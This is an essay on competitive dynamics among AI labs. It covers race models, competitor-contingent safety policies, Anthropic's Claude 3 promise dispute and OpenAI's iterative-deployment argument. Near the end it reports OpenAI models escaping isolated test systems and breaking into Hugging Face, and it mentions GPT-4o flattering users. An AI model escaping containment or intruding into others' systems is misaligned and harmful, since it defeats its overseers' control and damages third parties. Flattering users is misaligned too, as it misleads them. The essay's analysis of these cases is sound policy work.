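Amodei thinks the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma". By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that competition kept any company from slowing down alone.

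In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its competitors do, so it isn't really following anyone. A reluctant follower is in what game theorists call an assurance game. It prefers that everybody be careful but doesn't want to be careful alone. It would slow down once it trusted the others to do so, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma would need a penalty for racing.

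Racing may also not be in a company's interest at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risk of disaster, that people may overestimate the gains, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If the danger is large enough, slowing down is better even when a competitor doesn't. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), endless racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high. This is a problem for the follower's argument, since the more dangerous a company believes AI to be, the weaker its excuse for racing.

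### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

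A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (another team's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that all choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

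$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the safety level is 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The payoffs show how two teams that would both prefer total safety end up there:

| Team A's safety | Team B's safety | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
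|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Team A gains a little by dropping from total safety to 0.8. Team B loses a lot, but can recover some of it by also dropping to 0.8. Both are now worse off than at the start, but each can still gain by cutting further, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5.

Adding teams increases the risk. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Reducing enmity greatly lowers the risk, and halving *e* in the two-team case is enough to restore total safety.

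Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the two-team case rises from 1/2 when neither team knows any capabilities to 2/3 when both know their own, or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. AI companies publish benchmark scores with most releases, so they are probably closer to this case than to total ignorance. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. Both results can be right, because secrecy may lead companies that can't cooperate to take fewer risks, while companies that are trying to cooperate need to see what the others are doing.

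Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that publicly binds itself to total safety, but the result can be calculated from their rules. With two teams, the other team's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its competitor has become more careful too. The promise has to be binding, since the careful team could gain by breaking it. With five teams, the same promise lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, and the careful team almost never wins. The case for keeping up with careless competitors is therefore much stronger in a crowded field than between two companies.

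### Where the model doesn't fit product releases

The model's assumption of a single winner fits worst. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models at the same time, their ranking can change within weeks, and a company in second place still has customers. The reward for being slightly faster is therefore much smaller than in the model, but companies can compete for it again a few weeks later. They should feel less pressure over any one release, but the pressure continues with every release that follows.

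*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) comes closer to modeling product releases, although its race still has a finish line. In every round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe development and share that round's market in proportion to their speed. A safe team facing an unsafe one that is twice as fast gets a third of the market, or all of it if the unsafe team is caught. If the chance of catching the unsafe team is one in four, the safe team's average share rises to half, before subtracting the cost of its precautions. A careful company could therefore keep up in such a market without cutting safety, as long as customers or regulators could identify competitors that did.

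The winner's AI is also the only source of danger in the 2013 model. When several companies sell capable AI systems, any of them could cause harm, and a careful leader doesn't remove the risk from a careless company in third place. Teams in the 2013 model also can't earn money from one AI to build the next. The model therefore leaves out the third step of the follower's argument, and probably understates what a real company loses by releasing late.

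The single-winner assumption would fit better if companies expected one model to put its owner permanently ahead, for example by automating AI research. A company that believes this has a reason to race that ordinary product competition doesn't provide.

Some experimental evidence supports the follower's argument about how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it accumulated a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study traces unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as to participants' taste for risk. However, participants who chose unsafe development endangered only their own payoff, while an AI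 company can also endanger people who never agreed to the race.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have written this kind of reasoning into their safety policies. The policies cover safeguards rather than release dates, but they affect speed because a company that requires weaker safeguards has less work to finish before a launch.

OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, gives the reason: such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards in that area of risk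 only if it

- judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledged the change publicly, and
- kept its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shared information to prove it.

The clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions do impose limits, though. If every company followed them, none could start a decline, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor it was reacting to. But one careless developer could lower the minimum for everyone. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the extra risk was meaningful, and several companies could each add an amount of risk that seemed negligible next to what already existed.

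Anthropic's change went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study safety effectively. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

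Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. A reluctant follower in an assurance game would behave this way. But Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to rush is greatest. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the latest version still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

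Competition was only part of the reason for the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) also said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model was dangerous, that the US government had moved slowly on safety, and that some future safeguards might be impossible without collective action. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". A company without competitors couldn't meet that standard either, but it could stop and wait, so competition still explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause.

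Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic might need to pause for years to protect its models against state-backed attackers, and that pausing alone while the evidence of danger was unclear would probably look like a false alarm. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. METR suggested then that they include an escape clause for a company whose competitors kept going, which would require the company to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy does not require such a company-wide admission before it goes ahead.

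Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, though the policy he led describes a "collective action problem". If Anthropic's leaders don't expect competitors to ever agree to slow down, the promise to match careful competitors may never apply.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people's impression that it had bound itself to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and he asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. This is a serious drawback of the change. In the two-team case above, one team's promise led the other to be more careful only because the promise was binding.

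### When everyone is following

Any competitor can make the same argument. In 2018, three years before Anthropic existed, OpenAI's charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge. In early 2026 the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. If each company says that it is only keeping up with the others, we can't tell from the argument who sets the pace. Perhaps nobody does. In the race model, all the teams cut safety in response to each other, and no team has to start it. But then the excuse applies equally to every company, including those with no interest in safety.

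A follower that reaches the frontier also puts pressure on its competitors. As early as 2024, some critics said that Anthropic's frontier models heightened dangerous competition. An added competitor also shortens the pooled interval between releases, even if no company speeds up. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a third team to the two-team case raises the chance of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3, so they recommended encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it instead, would also have reduced the number of competitors.

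Anthropic's defenders can fairly object that the teams in the model are all alike. A new company that takes more care than the others might win customers from them, or show them how to make their own AI models safer. This justifies joining the race only if the benefit outweighs the extra pressure, and the follower's argument doesn't establish that it does.

The argument does predict, however, that a company that is only following should slow down when it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a poor test of this because its leads were short. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two days after Claude Fable 5.1. A company that kept the same pace with a six-month lead would find it much harder to blame its competitors.

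## The view that safety-focused companies set the pace

Some critics say that the companies most worried about a race did more than anyone else to bring it about. OpenAI, whose founders wanted to build AI safely, launched ChatGPT, which began the rush. Anthropic's founders had led the work at OpenAI that made ChatGPT possible, then started a competing company. Many of these critics belong to the AI safety movement themselves and argue their case on two of its forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good).

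### The founders' part in scaling GPT

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that several members of its future founding team had developed scaling laws in 2019, which show that a model improves predictably as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws. Brown was also first author on the GPT-3 paper.

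Karen Hao's book on OpenAI explains how safety researchers came to lead this work. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams began work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, starting with simulated backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on a language model good enough to discuss human values with people, so he and Alec Radford, who had developed the first GPT, worked towards much larger versions. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach, but Amodei insisted, and Altman and other leaders backed him. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any previous language model of its kind.

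According to Hao, Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company could use its lead to make the model safe. This plan needed secrecy and control over releases, and Amodei had neither. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, and it opened the API two weeks later. Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had already decided on the release while letting opponents think they had a say.

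An Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but her account agrees with Anthropic's own on who did the scaling.

Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback with Amodei at OpenAI, has described a better defence of early scaling. If developers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and somebody could later have jumped straight to very powerful models. Scaling early spreads the jump over several years and gives people time to react. In hindsight he thought this benefit was real and probably outweighed the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that large models also increase the demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them and the danger of a sudden jump returns. Microsoft did build more data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia did expand production. That makes the defence weaker than it looked in 2020, though it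 doesn't show that waiting would have been safer.

### Whether others would have scaled anyway

How early was GPT-3? Anthropic's essay gives a figure that allows a rough estimate. In the mid-2010s, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems was growing about tenfold a year. Training a language model takes computing power roughly in proportion to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. If GPT-3 had *n* times as many parameters as the previous largest model and used *d* times as much text, its lead over the trend was about

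$$\text{lead in years} \approx \log_{10}(n \times d)$$

With *n* = 10 and the same amount of text, the lead is one year. With ten times as much text, it is two years. By this estimate, if OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3, somebody else would have trained a similar model in 2021 or 2022.

The estimate assumes that somebody else would have paid for it, which Hao doubts. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders weren't interested when their researchers asked for similar resources. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a model without a clear idea of its use.

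Hao's evidence is awkward for both the critics and the founders. It suggests that other companies would have been slow to scale on their own, but also that GPT-3, the model Anthropic's founders built, didn't start the race. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it, and researchers elsewhere became more interested, but most executives didn't act for another two and a half years. By then Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI, so although they had sped up the research that ChatGPT depended on, other people decided to launch it.

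### What Anthropic promised, and to whom

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Some of the evidence that it made such a promise is written or recorded, and the rest is what people remember hearing.

In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Neither published statement rules out releasing the best model in the world.

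Amodei went a little further in public interviews. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or try to build models far bigger than anyone else's, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic hadn't caused the recent acceleration, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He added that Anthropic did a lot to stay on the frontier once the acceleration had happened. A listener could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stay close behind the leader, although Amodei didn't promise that it would.

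The private accounts are much stronger. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion from June 2024. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, recalled a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for others to go first. A later critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, another Anthropic investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

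These recollections may not be independent, because Gwern wrote after Moskovitz's account had become public and described the impression as one that everyone else seemed to share. In an earlier comment on *Core views*, a reader reported hearing recently from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This is also second-hand, but the reader had no reason to fit it to a dispute about Claude 3.

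According to a leaked document, however, Anthropic told potential investors in spring 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Commenters on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the main LessWrong discussion of the launch, argued over whether Amodei could honestly have told investors this while telling Moskovitz that Anthropic would stay behind. Gwern thought he could, because a company can train the best model without releasing it. Two leading companies might even hold improvements in reserve, so that any newcomer who spent billions catching up would immediately fall behind again. Others found it hard to believe that investors would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Gwern's reading is possible, but nothing in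 the leaked wording suggests that investors would have understood it that way.

### The Claude 3 launch

Anthropic's announcement described Claude 3 Opus, the largest version, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Its *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) said that Opus set a new standard in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Anthropic explained in the announcement that it wanted to lead because it hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society.

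The benchmark results were less clear. Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. The opening post of *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that engineers reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model. In another participant's test of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But after using Opus for a day, the original poster found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics than its scores suggested, and decided that it did advance the frontier a little. Slashdot's *Claude 3 Surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena For the First Time* reported that Opus later passed GPT-4 in users' votes on Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena.

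Critics said Anthropic had misled somebody whether or not Opus was better than its competitors. If it wasn't, the announcement was wrong, and if it was, Anthropic had misled the people who expected the company to stay behind.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he had studied the company's strategy before joining and never thought it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He remembered a vaguer position, that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would improve capabilities for the sake of safety research. In a later discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he attributed the dispute to an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it. He said he had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined in 2023 and had never heard them promise not to advance the state of the art. Another participant offered to bet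 that his explanation was wrong.

Hubinger's evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic had a firm policy that all its staff knew about. It is much less informative about what Amodei told an investor in private.

A participant in the discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This weakens the defence that Claude 3 was too small an advance to matter.

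Whether Claude 3 broke a promise depends on which version of the promise one accepts:

| Supposed promise | Evidence | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally not to publish capabilities research | Anthropic's 2023 essay | No |
| Not to race ahead or build far bigger models than others | Amodei's podcast interview | Probably not |
| Not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Moskovitz's impression | Arguably |
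| To release only second-best models | Gwern's recollection | Yes, if users' votes are the measure |

### Whether an unpublished promise can be broken

A private promise still counts. If Amodei assured Moskovitz that Anthropic would stay behind, Moskovitz could rely on that when deciding whether to support the company, and breaking the promise would wrong him. But outsiders can't check the wording. The word "meaningfully" could be used to excuse almost any launch, and someone hoping for a commitment can mistake a sincere description of current plans for one.

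One participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* advised treating any company's statement as a plan that the company will drop if it starts to hurt the business, unless someone could sue or fine the company for doing so. This advice is sensible for predicting what companies will do but too lenient for judging them, because a company could use reassurances to attract money and staff without ever being held responsible for them.

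The most likely explanation is that Anthropic intended in 2022 to stay slightly behind the frontier, that Amodei and some of his staff described this more firmly than they meant it, and that the company gave up the intention without saying so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 bases decisions on how dangerous a model is, regardless of what competitors have released, so a safe model could be far ahead of everyone else's. Some supporters thought the policy added to the earlier restraint, and Anthropic did little to correct them, although it benefited from their trust.

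The first two generations of Claude were weaker than GPT-4, so they aren't evidence of whether Anthropic was keeping a promise. A company that can't take the lead will stay behind regardless of what it has promised. Claude 3 was the first real test after GPT-4, and Anthropic advertised it as the leading model.

### Drawing in money and talent

Critics make the wider charge that safety-focused companies brought people and money into a race they said they feared. They see this pattern in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind attracted early investors who worried about AI, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Altman and Musk distrusted DeepMind under Google and founded OpenAI. Amodei's group distrusted Altman and founded Anthropic, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first investors. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the last but also added a competitor. Anthropic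 later took $8 billion from Amazon, which was not particularly known for worrying about AI.

The founders' departure from OpenAI already had some of the logic of a race. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws had put them "on a clock", because the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising and they might be too late if they waited to start.

Tallinn accepts that people can fairly criticize him for investing in something he thinks dangerous, but he thinks Anthropic would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks its founders chose investors like him to limit the pressure for profit, and he concedes that such investors may have helped with early recruiting. Tallinn has an obvious interest in concluding that his investment made little difference to how much Anthropic raised, but other former OpenAI staff have raised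 money easily, which supports his view.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* goes further and argues that a strong competitor reduces investment in the leader. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors might give it $*X* billion. With two comparable companies, neither could charge as much or be sure of winning, so investors might give each only $*X*/3 billion, or two-thirds as much in total. This holds only if competition lowers expected profits enough to deter investors. Participants in the Claude 3 discussion doubted that Anthropic had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 also makes it hard to believe that competition has left the industry short of capital.

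The charge is more convincing about talent. In 2021, very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3, and Anthropic gave several of them a new place to do it. It also appealed to engineers who might have refused to work for a company that seemed careless. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, recommended jobs there, though mostly roles with some connection to safety.

Defenders reply, as Amodei did to Roose, that if worried engineers stayed away, the work would be left to careless people. They think any delay would be small by comparison. Whether they are right depends on how replaceable the engineers are. If a company could easily hire others, their absence would hardly slow it, and their presence might make it more careful. The absence of exceptionally good engineers would slow it more. Anthropic's founders were probably that hard to replace in 2020, while an ordinary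 engineer joining a company of thousands in 2026 probably isn't. Anthropic's founders also took their experience away from OpenAI, which may have slowed OpenAI for a time.

### Starting the race and speeding it up

Critics often switch between claiming that a company started the race and claiming that it sped the race up. The first claim means that, without the company, no comparable rush would have happened for a long time. The second means that the rush would have come anyway, but later or more slowly. The evidence for the second claim is better.

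OpenAI has the strongest claim to have started the race, since ChatGPT set off Google's code red and the investment that followed. But cancelling the launch would have changed little, because OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 and some chatbots a few months later. Without OpenAI, the delay would have been longer. Google had LaMDA and DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow in 2023, so a public chatbot was technically close, but Google lacked a reason to risk its reputation and its search business. Pichai's estimate that Google would have launched a few months later seems optimistic if no competitor had shown that the public wanted such a product. A delay of a year or more is plausible. The critics' guess of at least a few years is possible but hard to support, given how much Google had already built.

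Anthropic played a smaller and more unusual part in starting the race, because its existence as a competitor may have mattered more than anything it sold. If Hao is right that a false rumour about Claude hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, Anthropic set the pace in November 2022 without releasing anything. One forum writer suspected in 2023 that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed, but gave this only about a 30% chance.

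Claude's release in March 2023 probably did little to speed up AI releases. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an anonymous post on the EA Forum, warned that it would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft, but both companies had already announced their chatbots in February. From Claude 3 onwards, Anthropic was better placed to speed up releases because it had models that customers preferred to OpenAI's. In October 2024 it was also the first leading company to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, which gave its competitors a new kind of product to match.

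Anthropic's leaders now say publicly that the race may need to slow down. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed it. Critics can fairly say that some signatories helped create the need for the petition. But Meta, Google and several Chinese companies are now building frontier models, so the companies that helped start the race could no longer end it by dropping out.

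## OpenAI's case that frequent releases are safer

Critics say that OpenAI started a race, or sped one up, by launching ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that releasing models early and often makes AI safer. It set out the reasoning behind this policy, iterative deployment, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4, and again in March 2025 in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. The case comes down to three claims:

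- Small steps give people and institutions time to adapt.
- Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
- Releasing weaker systems early avoids a sudden jump to a powerful one later.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to understand and regulate AI, and economies time to adjust. It said most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred learning from each release to planning without that experience. It also wanted to avoid leaving developers only "one shot to get it right". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the idea as a claim that people prepare better for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) when they have concrete AIs to think about.

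The 2025 statement bases the policy on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one leap. In that case, developers would learn little from today's models about the dangerous one to come, and could only practise by treating weak models with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said people's opinions of ChatGPT's launch depended on which of these views they held. But someone can expect gradual progress and still object to the launch because it sped up the race.

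OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the old approach. Its statement originally called that kind of caution "disproportionate", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, but OpenAI later changed the word to "outsized". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He seems to be right, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the effects as it went. A company can therefore deploy iteratively without hurrying, so it needs a separate argument for doing it fast.

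### Whether more releases mean smaller steps

If capability grows at a rate *g* and a company releases a flagship every *d* days, the average step between releases is

$$s = g \times d$$

The average time between OpenAI's releases fell from 219 days in the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to 67 days since GPT-5. The capability gain per release shrank only if capability grew less than about 3.3 times as fast in the later period. Capability growth has sped up, so the gain per release has shrunk proportionally less than the time between releases, if it has shrunk at all.

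Some releases are small steps. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. GPT-5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so society had little new to adapt to.

Institutions, however, need time to adapt more than they need small steps, and capability grows by the same total amount over a year whether a company releases one model or six. Frequent releases give institutions earlier notice. If a company's best model improves steadily and every release is up to date, the public version is behind by half the release interval on average. That was about 110 days at OpenAI's old interval and is about 34 at the new one.

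Eleven weeks' extra notice is useful to a software company but not to a legislature. California's SB 53 took effect almost three years after GPT-4's launch, and OpenAI had released six more flagship models by then. OpenAI could fairly answer that legislators would have been even slower without seeing the models. That is a good argument for releasing some models, but it gives less support to releasing a new one every two months.

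A small average improvement can also hide a large one in a particular area. GPT-6 Astra scored the same as the previous model on Artificial Analysis' general index, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, so the people who defend those systems faced a large increase in capability after a short interval.

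### What use can teach

OpenAI has good evidence that it learns from how people use its models. About two years after opening the GPT-3 API, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that deployment had exposed limitations in existing tests. It also learned from the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Its tests had missed the model's flattery of users, and it withdrew the update within days.

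In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Because the users were all OpenAI staff, the case shows the value of trying a model on a small, closely watched group, but not that the public needed to have it too.

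A large public release does have one advantage over a small trial, which is that it can expose uncommon faults. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of its appearing at least once in *N* independent conversations is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Ten thousand test conversations have about a 1% chance of producing it, while ten million conversations with users will almost certainly produce it. But someone still has to notice the fault. Users quickly noticed the flattery and had good reason to complain, whereas a person who gets useful help with a cyberattack won't report it.

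The same formula shows why a clean record is weak evidence about very rare disasters. If one conversation in a billion led to a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through 100 million conversations without one. Waiting to learn from the first case would also be unacceptable. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall a weapon design that a model has already helped someone produce.

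OpenAI's own policy reflects this. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the next level, Critical. The 2025 statement also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Learning from use is therefore a sound policy for visible, reversible harms, but a poor substitute for preventing harms that are hidden or irreversible.

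Frequent releases can also make it harder to learn from each model. With a new flagship every two months or so, OpenAI may release the next model before slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, appear in the current one.

### Avoiding a sudden jump

Early release reduces the gap between what a company has built and what the public has seen. If OpenAI kept four successive models to itself and released the fifth, users would have to adjust to five models' worth of changes at once. Regular releases prevent this, whether or not they affect how fast OpenAI builds the models.

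Frequent releases don't prevent a jump in what OpenAI can build. In 2023 the company wrote that many of its staff thought the safest path was for AGI to arrive soon and then progress slowly, partly because less unused computing power would have built up for a sudden leap. This resembles Christiano's defence of early scaling, and both arguments are weaker if early progress leads companies to buy more chips. OpenAI's argument supports building models early, which a company can do without releasing any of them.

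Frequent releases may even make a later jump more likely. ChatGPT introduced the public to language models fairly gently, but it also brought in billions of dollars and alarmed Google into moving faster. If a release raises *g*, everyone learns about AI earlier, but AI also advances faster.

A model can be dangerous before there is any decision to make about releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from isolated systems during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. Hugging Face therefore had no chance to get used to that model first, though public experience with similar models might have helped it prepare.

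### What forecasters said about GPT-4

OpenAI has known since at least 2023 that its releases affect its competitors. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI used "acceleration risk" to mean the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI consulted forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions about the GPT-4 launch, and they considered the launch's timing, its publicity and how OpenAI sold the model.

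Forecasters expected another six months' delay or quieter publicity to reduce acceleration. But OpenAI published only the direction of these effects, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasters thought the delay would slow the race by a week or half a year.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March anyway. It wrote that recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, had shown the limits of keeping quiet when a model makes new abilities easily accessible. A separate analysis of GPT-4's international impact found that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries.

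One reasonable defence of the March launch is that much of the acceleration had already happened. Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbots in February, and Microsoft's was already running on GPT-4, so waiting another six months might have gained little. The forecasts can't show whether that is right, because nobody can check a prediction about a delay that never took place, even if the forecaster has a good record in competitions. Still, the people OpenAI chose to ask thought that launching later would slow the race, and OpenAI has to count that against its case for frequent releases.

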